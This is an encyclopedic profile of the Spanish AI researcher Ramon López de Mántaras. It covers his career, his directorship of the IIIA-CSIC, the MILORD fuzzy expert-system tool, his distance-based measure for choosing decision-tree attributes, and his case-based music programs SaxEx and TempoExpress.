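# Ramon López de Mántaras: career, research and public role

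## How did he enter artificial intelligence and come to found and direct the CSIC's institute?

Ramon López de Mántaras (born 1952) is a Spanish computer scientist who has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since 1975. His research has mainly covered machine learning, reasoning with uncertain knowledge, and programs that use past cases to solve new problems. In 1985 he started the AI group at the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC). The group grew into the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA), which he directed from 2007 to 2019.

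López de Mántaras described his field to Aleu (2001) in modest terms. In *Una odissea artificial*, a feature in the Catalan weekly El Temps, he said that AI researchers try to program computers to do tasks that we say need intelligence when people do them.

### Mondragón, Toulouse and the sense of touch

López de Mántaras comes from Sant Vicenç de Castellet, in the province of Barcelona. He qualified as an electrical engineer at the technical engineering school of Mondragón, in the Basque Country, in 1973. He moved to the University of Toulouse III in France, where he took a degree in automatic control (the engineering of systems that regulate themselves) in 1974 and a doctorate in 1977. These dates come from his own page on the institute's website, *Prof. Dr. Ramon Lopez de Mantaras*.

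The biographies differ on the field of that doctorate. His own page lists it as physics, Fundación Bankinter's *Ramon López de Mántaras* lists it as electrical engineering, and he called it automatic control in a later memoir. The thesis was in robotics. He did the work under Josep Aguilar-Martin at LAAS, a systems laboratory of the French research council CNRS, and held an assistant's post at the university from October 1975 to June 1977.

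López de Mántaras's thesis was about recognizing objects by touch. An artificial hand closed on a solid object, and a program had to work out from the hand's readings what kind of object it was. The Mihailo Pupin Institute had built the human-shaped hand, which engineers knew as the Belgrade hand. López de Mántaras wanted the program to learn the differences between objects, which makes the thesis an early piece of machine learning, in which programs build or improve their rules from data.

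A few years later, *Estimation recursive d'une partition* (Aguilar-Martín, Balssa and López de Mántaras, 1981) explained how a program can do this. It treated each observation as a list of N numbers, and so as a point in a space of N dimensions. Objects of one kind should give points that lie close together. The algorithm describes each such cluster, or class, by a mean, which marks its centre, and a covariance, which measures how widely and in which directions the points spread. It creates and modifies classes as the data arrive, and does not need the number of kinds of object to be set beforehand. The paper called this self-learning, and researchers now call it unsupervised learning.

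The word "recursive" in the title means that a program can update an average without keeping every earlier reading. If a class has n members with mean m, and a new reading x joins it, the new mean is m + (x − m)/(n + 1). For example, adding a reading of 15 to a class of four members with a mean of 10 raises the mean to 11. The program can update the covariance in a similar way. Aguilar-Martín and colleagues kept the calculations simple so that the method could run while data were still coming in, which suits a robot, and they gave object recognition in robotics as an example.

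López de Mántaras writes that, to the best of his knowledge, the thesis was the first work to develop a computational approach to learning to tell solid objects apart by touch with an anthropomorphic hand. His publication list supports the date, since it includes a 1976 paper on the tactile recognition of solids that he presented at a conference in Toulouse with Aguilar-Martin and two other colleagues, G. Banon and M. Briot. The paper doesn't establish whether anyone elsewhere had done such work earlier, so the claim to be first rests on his own word.

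### Trillas, Zadeh and Berkeley

In 1976, while López de Mántaras was still working on his thesis, the Toulouse laboratory was visited by Lotfi Zadeh of the University of California at Berkeley, who had invented fuzzy sets, and Enric Trillas, a mathematician from Barcelona who had begun studying them a couple of years before. López de Mántaras says in his memoir *My Appreciation of Enric Trillas* that meeting the two in the same year "changed my life".

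Zadeh was a systems engineer. He told the BBVA Foundation that he believed in the power of mathematics but had come to find its precision a constraint, since subjects such as psychology and linguistics are not precise. He said he wanted to narrow the gap between classical mathematics and an imprecise world. Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be true to a degree between 0 and 1, rather than only true or false as in classical logic, so "this room is warm" may be true to degree 0.7. That number is not a probability, because someone who knows the exact temperature can still hesitate to call the room warm.

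When statements can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, "and" needs a new rule. Francesc Esteva and Lluís Godo, two logicians who later worked with López de Mántaras, name the three most prominent candidates in a dialogue for Mathware & Soft Computing (2014), the magazine of the European fuzzy logic society. The Gödel rule takes the smaller of the two degrees. The product rule multiplies them. The Łukasiewicz rule adds them and subtracts 1, and gives 0 if the result is negative. For statements true to degrees 0.7 and 0.6, the three rules give 0.6, 0.42 and 0.3. When the degrees are only 0 and 1, all three agree with the classical "and". The choice between such rules became a practical one for the Spanish group when it started to build medical programs.

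He left for Berkeley in the autumn of 1977 to study fuzzy systems and AI under Zadeh. The memoir is a tribute, so it naturally credits the two men. But in an account of his career on the website of Pompeu Fabra University (UPF) in Barcelona, he says he went because he had learnt that several top American universities already offered postgraduate programmes in AI. A fellowship from the education league of the Basque industrial cooperatives made the move possible. He worked as a research assistant in Berkeley's Electronics Research Laboratory from March 1978 and took his master's degree in computer science in 1979.

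### The transformer program and a second doctorate

Back in the Basque Country, he taught computer science at Mondragón. From October 1979 to September 1980, he worked as a research engineer at IKERLAN, a technology centre in the same town. At IKERLAN, he wrote an expert system to help engineers design high-power electrical transformers.

An expert system is a program that solves problems in a field by applying rules taken from human specialists. Its builders question the specialists and write down what they learn in the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". Aleu gives the example of Prospector, an American program that predicted mineral deposits from geological data and became famous for finding molybdenum worth millions of dollars. She adds that some knowledge was hard to express as rules, some fields needed more rules than computers of the time could handle, and the programs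 occasionally gave absurd answers.

On his page, López de Mántaras calls the transformer program the first expert system in Spain and one of the earliest in Europe, and in the account on UPF's website he dates it to 1980. The claim is plausible but lacks outside confirmation. Both statements are his own, and none of the selected publications on his page describes the program. Those from around 1980 deal with pattern classification. An industrial design tool from a regional technology centre could easily have gone unpublished, as could any rival program.

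Trillas brought López de Mántaras back to Barcelona by offering him a post as teaching assistant at the Technical University of Catalonia (UPC) in September 1980. Trillas then supervised his second doctorate, in computer science, which he completed in 1981. The dissertation, on machine learning for pattern classification, continued the Toulouse work. López de Mántaras became an associate professor in January 1982 and had tenure from January 1985.

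The circle he had joined was small and lively. Esteva recalls in Mathware & Soft Computing that an interest in logic was very rare in a Spanish mathematics faculty in the mid-1970s, and that he and his colleagues felt like pioneers. Trillas ran a weekly seminar on fuzzy logic and promoted a series of autumn meetings on applied logic in Mallorca, where the few Spaniards in the field met colleagues from the rest of Europe. The French computer scientist Bouchon-Meunier (2015) recalls in *Enric Trillas Barcelona* that she met Trillas at a congress in Las Palmas in 1982 and then discovered the rest of his group, in which she includes López de Mántaras.

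### From Blanes to Bellaterra

In 1984 Trillas became president of the CSIC. Early the next year he asked López de Mántaras to start an AI department at a new CSIC centre, the Centre for Advanced Studies in Blanes, a coastal town about 70 kilometres north of Barcelona. Research began there in October 1985.

López de Mántaras had three senior collaborators and a few graduate students. Jaume Agustí came from the Autonomous University of Barcelona. Aguilar-Martin, his former supervisor, was on leave from the CNRS, and Settimo Termini was on leave from its Italian counterpart, the CNR. According to Esteva, Aguilar-Martin led the centre's first research project, on expert systems and the handling of vagueness and uncertainty. According to his own page, López de Mántaras was at the UPC until December 1985 and spent the first half of 1986 as a visiting professor at the University of Paris VI. He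 joined the CSIC as a tenured scientist in June 1986, eight months after the group began work, and became a full research professor in February 1989.

The group's early work centred on MILORD, a tool for building expert systems that López de Mántaras designed with Carles Sierra, then a doctoral student. Doctors used it to diagnose pneumonia, among other things. The work attracted logicians. Esteva, who had taken part from the start, moved to Blanes full time in 1987 and became director of the whole centre. Godo came the same year. Aleu reports that the group based an electronic trading system on the Blanes fish auction, with the idea that a software agent could one day bid for an absent buyer.

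The group became an institute in two steps, according to the timeline in IIIA-CSIC's *Annual Report 2020* (2021). In 1991, while still in Blanes, the group began what the timeline calls pre-launch activities and started putting the institute's name on its papers. The institute was officially founded in 1994, when the group moved to a new building on the campus of the Autonomous University of Barcelona in Bellaterra. The IIIA celebrated its 25th anniversary in December 2019, counting from its legal founding in 1994.

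### Who directed the institute

Short biographies often do not separate his founding of the institute from his time as director. *Ramon López de Mántaras*, a speaker's page from the CCCB, Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture, describes him as the institute's "founder and director", which could easily lead readers to think he ran it from the beginning.

Francesc Esteva, not López de Mántaras, was the founding director of the CSIC's institute, the IIIA. The biographical note in Mathware & Soft Computing lists Esteva as director from the institute's creation in 1994 until 2007, and Esteva also gives 1994 as the start of his term in *Francesc Esteva' Home Page*. He had directed the Blanes centre, the group's parent body, from 1987 to 1994. López de Mántaras lists a single term as director, from October 2007 to April 2019. The Bankinter biography, whose career entries stop before 2007,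 lists him as deputy director. He was therefore the institute's second director, taking over thirteen years after it opened.

Aleu's feature of September 2001 is weak evidence against the dates López de Mántaras gives, because it introduces him as director of the IIIA in the middle of Esteva's term. This is most likely a journalist's mistake, since Esteva's own account and the fuzzy logic society's both match those dates. The Catalan terminology journal Terminàlia also called him director in an interview from 2023 or later, when Sierra had held the post for several years.

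The word "founder" is better supported, provided it refers to the group. Trillas gave the commission to López de Mántaras, and the institute's annual report matches his account. In the dialogue between Esteva and Godo, however, the question about Blanes describes a group led by López de Mántaras, Agustí, Aguilar-Martin and Termini. The initiative came from Trillas, and López de Mántaras writes that without him the institute "would certainly not exist".

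### The institute in his time and since

He took over an institute with an established policy, which *A Survey of Artificial Intelligence Research at the IIIA* (López de Mántaras, 2014) describes as concentrating on a few areas of AI, balancing basic research with applications, and paying particular attention to doctoral training and the transfer of results to industry. In the year he became director, the IIIA began coordinating Agreement Technologies, a Spanish research network of more than 100 researchers with a budget of over five million euros.

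Public funding fell after that. Esteva complained in 2014 that severe cuts to Spanish research had left his line of work without collaborators or doctoral students, and he thought basic research would need many years to recover. IIIA-CSIC says its budget fluctuated in the decade from 2010, but private contracts made up for the lost public funds and outside income stayed at around one million euros a year. Its permanent scientists were also growing older, and in its report for 2020, the year after López de Mántaras stepped down, the institute wrote that it urgently needed to rejuvenate itself.

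Several counts of the institute's size and output exist, and they date from different times. The earliest is in his tribute to Trillas, which he wrote in 2012 or later, and the latest are in IIIA-CSIC's *Annual Report 2024*.

| Date | Full-time staff | Doctoral theses to date | Publications since 1985 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 or later | not given | over 80 | well over 2,000 | López de Mántaras |
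| 2020 | 81 | 100 | more than 3,000 | IIIA-CSIC |
| 2024 | 97 | 117 | over 3,000 | IIIA-CSIC |

The staff figures include doctoral students; of the 81 people in 2020, 21 were permanent researchers. The number of theses, about four a year between 2020 and 2024, is the most reliable measure of growth. The publication figure is less useful because the institute has kept repeating the "more than 3,000" that Sierra gave in *Message from the Director*, an undated welcome from around the 25th anniversary, so it should be read as a minimum. The 2024 budget was 4.93 million euros, about a quarter more than three years earlier, and 58% of it was tied to research projects.

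By the IIIA's count, four companies came out of the institute before or during his directorship. iSOCO, founded in 1999, made intelligent software components for internet applications. Strands, founded in 2004 as MusicStrands, built systems that recommend products to users and later concentrated on finance. Cognicor, founded in 2011, used results from the Agreement Technologies project to resolve customers' complaints automatically. The fourth, WWWOOOWWW, came later in his term. iSOCO and Strands were founded while Esteva was director, and the entrepreneurs were younger people. Francisco Martín, who founded both companies, had twice been a doctoral student of Enric Plaza at the institute. In a message for the anniversary, he thanked Plaza for taking him on and López de Mántaras and Esteva for backing his projects, and said the companies would not have existed without them. Sindhu Joseph,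 the founder of Cognicor, also took her doctorate at the institute.

Plaza was a doctoral student of López de Mántaras and one of the first to publish with him, from 1986 onwards. On his page, López de Mántaras singles out Plaza, Sierra and Pedro Meseguer as former students who became fellows of the European AI association. All three made their careers at the IIIA. Plaza works on learning systems, and in 2020 Meseguer headed the department of logic and reasoning. Sierra, whose doctoral thesis was the first version of MILORD, succeeded López de Mántaras as director in 2019 and still held the post when the institute published its report for 2024.

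## What did he contribute to machine learning and to reasoning with uncertainty?

López de Mántaras's main work on uncertain knowledge in the 1980s was MILORD, the Blanes group's expert-system tool, which lets specialists state their certainty in words. His main contribution to machine learning in the following years was a new way to choose the tests in a decision tree, a program that classifies an example by applying one test to it at each branch.

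### MILORD: calculating with words

MILORD calculated with expressions such as "quite possible" and "almost certain", which a doctor who suspects pneumonia is more likely to use than a number. It was a shell, an expert system without the knowledge, which specialists then supplied. *MILORD* (Godo, López de Mántaras and colleagues, 1989) describes two inference engines, which apply the rules, and a module that explains the conclusions. The other designers were Sierra and Albert Verdaguer, of a medical research institute in Barcelona.

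The specialist begins by choosing an ordered list of terms. One medical system in *Renoir, Pneumon-IA and Terap-IA* (Godo, López de Mántaras and colleagues, 2001) has nine: impossible, almost impossible, slightly possible, moderately possible, possible, quite possible, very possible, almost definite and definite. MILORD represents each term as a fuzzy subset of the numbers from 0 to 1, which is a curve that shows how well each number fits the term.

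Take an invented rule: "if the patient has a high fever and the X-ray shows a dense patch, then bacterial pneumonia is definite". Suppose the fever is "quite possible" and the patch "very possible". To keep the arithmetic simple, replace each curve with a single number and space the nine terms evenly, so that "quite possible" is 0.625 and "very possible" is 0.75. The three rules for "and" from fuzzy logic then give different answers:

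| Rule for "and" | Calculation | Result | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel (minimum) | smaller of 0.625 and 0.75 | 0.625 | quite possible |
| Product | 0.625 × 0.75 | 0.469 | possible |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.625 + 0.75 − 1 | 0.375 | moderately possible |

Because the rule is "definite", the diagnosis is as certain as the two conditions together. If the doctor had called the rule only "possible", taking the minimum would have lowered the diagnosis to "possible" as well.

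The product in the table falls between two terms, so the program replaces it with the nearest one. MILORD's designers called this step linguistic approximation. It ensures that every result is a word on the specialist's list. It also lets MILORD work out all the combinations in advance. Nine terms make 81 ordered pairs, and the program stores the answer for each pair in a lookup table. When a doctor enters a case, MILORD only has to look up the answers.

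Lopez de Mantaras, Meseguer and colleagues (1988), in *A fuzzy logic approach to the management of linguistically expressed uncertainty*, offered three sets of operations for "and", "or" and "if-then", and let the system's builder choose among them. The same evidence can lead to a different word under each set. Taking the minimum for "and" is convenient because it needs only the order of the terms, so nobody has to decide how much stronger "very possible" is than "quite possible". But it can overstate how likely a combination is. Ten conditions that are each "quite possible" still come out as "quite possible" together, although the chance that all ten hold may be small.

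MILORD also handled non-monotonic reasoning, in which a program withdraws a conclusion when new facts undermine it. Its successor, Milord II, divided a knowledge base into modules and let each module have its own terms and its own definition of "and". It could also turn measurements into words, so a specialist could write rules about a "normal" white blood cell count instead of 7,000 cells per cubic millimetre. A fuzzy set determined how well a patient's count fitted "normal".

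An early version of the work won the Digital Equipment Corporation European Artificial Intelligence Research Paper Award in 1987, which the computer company gave jointly with the European AI association. According to López de Mántaras, the winning paper came from an expert systems conference in Avignon, and the 1989 article extends it. Godo, López de Mántaras and colleagues (1988) acknowledge a research agreement with the company, so by then it was also helping to fund the work.

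### The medical systems and their tests

Medical specialists did much of the work on three large systems built with MILORD and Milord II. RENOIR was for doctors who did not specialize in rheumatology. PNEUMON-IA looked for the microbe behind a case of pneumonia caught outside hospital, and TERAP-IA suggested antibiotics to treat it. Pilar Barrufet developed TERAP-IA for a doctorate in medicine, with Verdaguer as one of two supervisors. López de Mántaras worked mainly on the tool and its logic, although he also co-wrote an article on RENOIR.

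Testing these systems was difficult because the right answer was often unknown. Godo and colleagues note that attempts to identify the microbe succeed in only about half of pneumonia cases. The testers therefore compared the programs with human specialists. For PNEUMON-IA, the program and each specialist rated in words how likely each possible cause was. The testers turned the words into numbers, measured the distance between each pair of lists of ratings, and grouped the closest lists together. Hernandez (1994), in *Validation of the Medical Expert-System RENOIR*, and Barrufet Barqué (2002), in *TERÀP-IA*, used similar comparisons.

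| System | Scope | Size | Comparison with specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| RENOIR | 37 rheumatic diseases | 1,058 rules | 81 patients, 12 clinicians |
| PNEUMON-IA | 22 causes of pneumonia | 659 rules | 76 patients, 5 specialists |
| TERAP-IA | treatment with over 35 antibiotics | about 100 modules | 58 patient records, 5 doctors |

In all three tests, the program differed from the specialists about as much as they differed from one another. PNEUMON-IA was much closer to the best specialist than to the worst. It also named more causes that nobody else had mentioned, largely because it considered viruses more often. In a smaller test on 32 hospital patients, RENOIR's diagnosis matched the one in the patient's records in 75% of cases.

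The 2001 account is more favourable to RENOIR than the original study. Godo and colleagues place the program near the top experts and call its performance very good. Hernandez reports only that RENOIR was no further from the clinicians than they were from each other, which is a weaker result because the 12 clinicians had three different levels of expertise. Agreement also doesn't prove that a diagnosis is right, and some of it arises by chance. *Controlling for chance agreement in the validation of medical expert systems* (Martin-Baranera, 2000) proposes a weighted kappa index, which compares the observed agreement with what chance alone would produce.

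There is little sign that RENOIR reached ordinary clinics. Alder, Michel and colleagues (2014), in *Computer-Based Diagnostic Expert Systems in Rheumatology*, reviewed 25 systems, including RENOIR, and concluded that none seemed to have succeeded in daily practice. They list only three that had been tested in a clinical setting independent of the developers, and RENOIR is not one of them. Developers of other systems in the review blamed the time it took to enter a patient's data. RENOIR was typical of its generation. Maojo (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial y medicina*, writes that the first medical AI systems had limited clinical success but led to later tools for supporting doctors' decisions.

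### Choosing the questions in a decision tree

RENOIR's thousand rules came from textbooks, published criteria and clinical experience, and people had to write each one. A program can instead learn rules, in the form of a decision tree, from cases whose answers are already known. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes one such program, ID3. It starts with all the training cases, picks one attribute (such as a symptom or an age group), and splits the cases into a branch for each value. It then repeats this on each branch until the cases there belong to a single class. The main problem is choosing which attribute to use at each step.

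ID3 picks attributes by using entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the classes occur in proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H(C) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An even mix of two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, and a group with only one class has an entropy of 0. Write A for the split that an attribute makes and H(C|A) for the average uncertainty about the class that remains after the split. The information gain is the reduction in uncertainty:

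gain = H(C) − H(C|A)

A known weakness of gain is that it favours attributes with many values. A patient's record number separates every case and so has the highest possible gain, but it is useless for diagnosing the next patient. Quinlan corrected for this with the gain ratio, which divides the gain by the entropy of the split itself, H(A). A split into many branches has a high H(A), which lowers its score.

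The gain ratio has its own weakness. If an attribute puts nearly all the cases on one branch, H(A) is close to 0, and dividing by it can turn a tiny gain into a high score.

López de Mántaras (1991), in *A Distance-Based Attribute Selection Measure for Decision Tree Induction*, approached the problem differently. An attribute divides the cases into groups, and so do the true classes. The best attribute is the one whose division is closest to the true one. He measured closeness by a distance:

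d = [H(C|A) + H(A|C)] / H(A,C)

H(C|A) is the uncertainty about the class once the attribute is known, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty about the attribute once the class is known. H(A,C) is the entropy of the two together. The distance is 0 when the two divisions are identical and 1 when they are independent. The idea of comparing divisions goes back to his Toulouse thesis on learning a partition, which he cites in the article.

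The distance has a simple relation to gain. Since H(A,C) = H(C) + H(A|C), subtracting both terms of the numerator from H(A,C) leaves H(C) − H(C|A), which is the gain. Therefore

1 − d = gain / H(A,C)

Like the gain ratio, the distance corrects the gain by dividing it. Its divisor, H(A,C), is safer because it is never smaller than H(C), so it cannot approach 0 while the classes are still mixed.

A small example shows the difference. Four of eight patients have a disease. A symptom appears in only one patient, who has the disease. The patients fall into four age groups of two. The disease affects both patients in the youngest group, one in each of the two middle groups, and none in the oldest.

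| Measure | Rare symptom | Age group |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the split, H(A) | 0.544 | 2 |
| Joint entropy, H(A,C) | 1.406 | 2.5 |
| Information gain | 0.138 | 0.5 |
| Gain ratio | 0.254 | 0.25 |
| Distance d (lower is better) | 0.902 | 0.8 |

Age group removes half the uncertainty about the disease, while the symptom removes about a seventh. The symptom still scores slightly higher on gain ratio because its H(A) is so low, but age group is clearly better on distance. Quinlan's remedy for such cases was to apply the gain ratio only to attributes with at least average gain. The average here is 0.319, so his remedy would exclude the symptom and leave age group. The distance selects age group without an additional rule.

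### Smaller trees, and a dispute about bias

López de Mántaras tested the distance against Quinlan's measures. The trees were about equally accurate, but those built with the distance were smaller than those built with the gain ratio, especially when some attributes had many more values than others. A smaller tree is easier for a person to read and check. The result on accuracy agreed with *An Empirical Comparison of Selection Measures for Decision-Tree Induction* (Mingers, 1989), which compared several measures in four domains. Mingers found that the choice of measure affected the size of a tree but not its accuracy, which did not fall even when the program picked attributes at random.

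Liu and White (1994) refuted that last finding in *The Importance of Attribute Selection Measures in Decision Tree Induction*. They generated artificial data with one useful attribute and between 1 and 80 useless ones. As the number of useless attributes grew, accuracy with information gain fell from 78.0% to 75.6%, which was not a statistically significant change. With random choice it fell from 77.0% to 52.7%, barely better than tossing a coin. Liu and White still expected the choice among the established measures to matter little, which fits López de Mántaras's result.

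The 1991 article also contains a proof that the distance is not biased towards attributes with many values. White and Liu (1994) disputed this in *Bias in Information-Based Measures in Decision Tree Induction*. In their simulations, gain, gain ratio and the new distance all favoured attributes with many values.

Both results can be correct because they concern different situations. The proof uses Quinlan's sense of bias, which compares an attribute with a copy that has one value split in two. If the split adds no information about the classes, the gain stays the same while H(A,C) grows, so the copy scores worse. In a real sample, however, even a meaningless split seldom leaves the class proportions exactly equal, so the gain usually rises slightly by chance.

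The more values a useless attribute has, the more informative it tends to look by chance. With v values, two classes and n cases, its expected gain is roughly (v − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits. For 100 cases and evenly spread values, that is about 0.007 for two values and 0.050 for eight, while H(A,C) only doubles, from about 2 bits to 4. The eight-valued attribute therefore scores about three and a half times as high as the two-valued one on 1 − d. White and Liu recommended measures based on the chi-square distribution because these account for the number of values in testing whether a result could be due to chance.

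Lopez de Mantaras, Cerquides and Garcia (1998) ran more experiments on the distance. The 1991 tests had been too few to show whether the difference in tree size was statistically significant. The new study used two standard tests, the sign test, which counts how often one method beats another, and the signed rank test, which also considers the size of the differences. It confirmed that the distance produced smaller trees than the gain ratio without losing accuracy. It found no significant difference in size between these trees and those built with plain gain, so the practical advantage was over Quinlan's correction, not his original measure. These results on size did not address the bias that White and Liu had studied in their simulations.

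By López de Mántaras's account, the article is among the 6% most cited papers in the journal *Machine Learning*. But the distance has not become a standard choice in software. The widely used Python library scikit-learn, for example, chooses splits by the Gini index unless the user asks for entropy. The Gini index is the probability that two cases drawn at random from a group, with replacement, belong to different classes. Scikit-learn makes only two-way splits, so an attribute cannot score well simply by having many branches. An attribute with many possible cutting points is still more likely to score well by chance.

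### Bayesian classifiers

López de Mántaras and Jesús Cerquides published a series of papers on probabilistic classifiers, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2003 and in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2005. The simplest such classifier, naive Bayes, treats attributes as independent within each class and multiplies their probabilities. The calculation is fast, but the assumption is often unrealistic, since symptoms such as fever and sweating tend to occur together. A tree-augmented version lets each attribute depend on one other attribute as well as on the class. Many such trees may fit the same data, and Cerquides and López de Mántaras worked on ways to take account of all of them, weighted by their probability, while keeping the calculation manageable.

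## How did he get computers to work from past cases, in music and in robotics?

In case-based reasoning (CBR), a program solves a new problem by finding a similar one that already has a solution and adapting that solution. The program keeps its past examples, whereas a decision tree or a Bayesian classifier uses them only to build a general model. López de Mántaras published on CBR with Enric Plaza from 1990, and the method later became the basis of his programs for expressive music and robot soccer.

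### The four steps

Plaza and the Norwegian computer scientist Agnar Aamodt described CBR in 1994 as a cycle of four steps. The program retrieves the stored cases most like the new problem. It reuses their solutions, usually with some changes. Someone then revises the result by trying it out or asking an expert, and repairing any errors. Finally, the program retains the solved problem as a new case.

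A simple example is the program for adding chords to melodies that López de Mántaras wrote in 1998 with Jordi Sabater and Josep Lluís Arcos. In *Making Music with AI*, he explains that the program first looked for similar passages in pieces that already had chords. If it found none, it turned to general rules of harmony, and if no rule applied, it went back and changed an earlier decision. Each correctly harmonized piece could join the collection, so the program needed the rules less as the collection grew. It failed much less often with both cases and rules than with either alone. His reason for starting from cases was that "it is the music that makes the rules".

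CBR suits fields where experts can do something well but cannot say how. *AI and Music* (de Mantaras and Arcos, 2002) points out that musicians learn to interpret a score through long observation and imitation. A recording contains that knowledge even if the player could never put it into rules, so a CBR program can start from recordings, without the hand-written rules that RENOIR needed. But it does need enough good examples, a sensible measure of similarity, and a way to adapt an old solution to a new problem.

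López de Mántaras also led a survey of the four steps, "Retrieval, Reuse, Revise, and Retention in CBR" (2006), with twelve co-authors, including Aamodt. He places it among the most cited 7.8% of papers in its journal, the *Knowledge Engineering Review*.

### SaxEx: copying a saxophonist's expression

A computer that plays a score exactly as written sounds monotonous. Musicians make a performance expressive by lengthening some notes, playing others louder and varying the rhythm. Early programs used rules to make these changes. One expert system for Bach fugues used rules from two expert players, but it worked well only for fugues in 4/4 time.

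In *Playing with Cases*, Lopez de Mantaras and Arcos (2012) argue that such rules get harder to find with each feature a program tries to control, because the features interact. A good rule for loudness may stop working once the timing varies too. Most earlier programs controlled two features, and a long-running project at the KTH institute in Stockholm controlled three.

*SaxEx* (Arcos, López de Mántaras and Serra, 1997) describes how the program of that name turned a flat performance of a jazz ballad into an expressive one. The program controlled five features: loudness, timing, vibrato, articulation (how smoothly one note joins the next) and attack (how a note begins). Xavier Serra, of Pompeu Fabra University, supplied the sound analysis. His software separates a recording into pure tones and a noisy remainder, so a program can measure and change the features of a note without spoiling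 the sound.

The user gives SaxEx a score and a recording of a saxophonist playing it with almost no expression. The program then treats each note in turn:

1. It works out the note's role in the phrase. For this it uses two theories of how listeners understand melody, one about the expectations that a few notes set up and one about which notes matter most in the structure.
2. It searches recorded human solos for notes with a similar role. If the note begins a descending run, for example, it looks for other notes that begin runs and prefers the descending ones.
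3. It copies the five features from the best match. If several notes match equally well, it follows the majority, and if that doesn't settle the matter, it picks one at random.

In the first phrase of "Autumn Leaves", SaxEx went from soft to loud over the four rising opening notes. It delayed the fifth note, lengthened the sixth and shortened the seventh. It added vibrato to the long notes and slid up to the eighth and ninth.

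In 1997, SaxEx had no revision step and stored each solution automatically, so a poor one could become a model for later phrases. The designers planned to let users choose which solutions to keep, and Arcos and López de Mántaras published an interactive version in 2001.

The evidence for the quality of SaxEx's playing is limited. In one set of experiments, it used three expressive performances of a phrase to play another phrase from the same piece. In a second set, it used performances of about fifty notes from some pieces to play twenty-note phrases from others. Arcos and colleagues report that it found relevant cases in both. They judged its loudness, timing and vibrato comparable to a human performance, and said articulation and attack needed more work. But they reported no test with independent listeners. The paper won an award at the 1997 International Computer Music Conference, and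 anyone could listen to the examples online.

### TempoExpress: changing the speed of a performance

TempoExpress had a much larger test. The program changes the tempo of a recorded saxophone phrase, which sound studios do by hand, for example to fit music to a video. Maarten Grachten developed it at the IIIA with Arcos and López de Mántaras, and wrote a doctoral thesis on it.

The simplest way to change a recording's tempo is to stretch every note by the same factor. Going from 120 to 80 beats per minute, a note of 0.5 seconds becomes one of 0.75 seconds. Software can do this without harming the sound, but a musician would play the slower version differently. For *A case based approach to expressivity-aware tempo transformation*, Grachten, Arcos and López de Mántaras (2006) recorded a professional saxophonist playing 14 phrases from four jazz standards, each at about twelve tempos. The player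 added more ornaments at slow tempos and merged more notes at fast ones. The paper also cites an experiment by Henkjan Honing in which listeners, judging by expression alone, could tell stretched recordings from originals more often than chance.

TempoExpress first compares what the musician played with the score and labels each difference as one of several types of event. In a transformation, one written note becomes one played note, perhaps longer or louder. A consolidation merges several written notes into one, and a fragmentation splits one written note into several. The other types cover notes the player leaves out, notes the player inserts, and short ornamental notes added before another note.

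The program finds the labels with an edit distance, the lowest total cost of turning one sequence into another. If d(i, j) is the lowest cost of matching the first i written notes to the first j played notes, then

d(i, j) = min [ d(i − K, j − L) + w ]

where w is the cost of an event that matches the last K written notes to the last L played ones. The program tries every allowed event and keeps the cheapest.

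Suppose the score has the same note twice and the player holds it once, for the full length of both. The player could have consolidated the two notes, or lengthened the first and deleted the second. If a consolidation costs 1, a lengthening 0.8 and a deletion 0.7, the program chooses the consolidation, because the other reading costs 1.5 in total. With badly chosen costs it would choose the other reading, a typical error in practice. About 13% of annotations were wrong at first. Tuning the costs on annotations that people had corrected reduced this to about 3%.

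**Finding a similar phrase.** The program looks for stored phrases that the saxophonist played at both the old and the new tempo, to within 10 beats per minute. It discards those whose melodies are very different and divides the rest into segments of about five notes. It then uses a second edit distance, between written notes, to find the most similar segment and pairs its notes with those of the new one.

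TempoExpress then compares how the saxophonist played the stored segment at the two tempos. In the published example, the player merged two written notes into one at the old tempo but played them separately at the new tempo. The matching part of the new phrase has only one written note, which the musician played as one note, so there is nothing to separate and the program cannot simply copy the labels.

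Instead, the program copies the change a listener would hear. In the stored segment, one sound became two, so the program splits the single note in two. The general rule treats a transformation (T) and a consolidation (C) as similar because each produces one sound, and two transformations (TT) and a fragmentation (F) as similar because each produces two. The stored change from C to TT therefore becomes a change from T to F. Where no rule applies, or a note has no partner in the stored segment, the program uses even stretching.

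### How well TempoExpress worked

Grachten and colleagues divided the 14 phrases into 64 segments. Each ordered pair of tempos for a segment gave one problem, 6,364 in all. In a leave-one-out test, the program had to transform each phrase without access to any recording of it. They then measured how far the program's version was from the saxophonist's own playing at the new tempo, and did the same for an evenly stretched version.

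| Change of tempo | TempoExpress, mean distance | Even stretching, mean distance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 0.0760 | 0.0786 | < 0.001 |
| Faster | 0.0791 | 0.0785 | 0.046 |

When slowing music down, TempoExpress came about 3% closer to the human performance than uniform stretching did. When speeding it up, TempoExpress gave no improvement, and uniform stretching was slightly closer. The low p-value for slowing down makes the result look stronger than it is, because each performance appears in many of the thousands of problems, so they are not independent trials.

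Grachten and colleagues attribute the weaker result at fast tempos to a lack of examples, since they had only one song above 220 beats per minute. But their list of recordings includes a second song with tempos up to 260, so this may not be the whole explanation. *TempoExpress*, a conference paper from the same year (Grachten 2006), described the system as better than uniform stretching without distinguishing between speeding up and slowing down.

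The distance measure is another weakness. To make it reflect human hearing, the researchers asked 92 people online which of two performances sounded more like a third. They kept the 20 questions on which listeners largely agreed, and adjusted ten parameters to fit the answers. The best settings typically predicted 70% to 85% of those same answers, where guessing would give 50%. Nobody rated the output of TempoExpress, partly because turning some changes into sound still took manual work. The researchers wrote that listeners' judgements would be preferable.

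The system also handled only a single melodic line, and all its examples came from one saxophonist. By 2012 the group had turned to the guitar, using sensors on the first ten frets to record the player's left-hand movements. The field has since moved on from SaxEx and TempoExpress, and most current programs for expressive performance use neural networks trained on far larger collections of recordings.

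### Can such programs be creative?

López de Mántaras used these systems to argue that computers can be creative. In *Making Music with AI*, he reasons that composing, performing and improvising are creative, so programs that do them are examples of artificial creativity. He then answers three objections.

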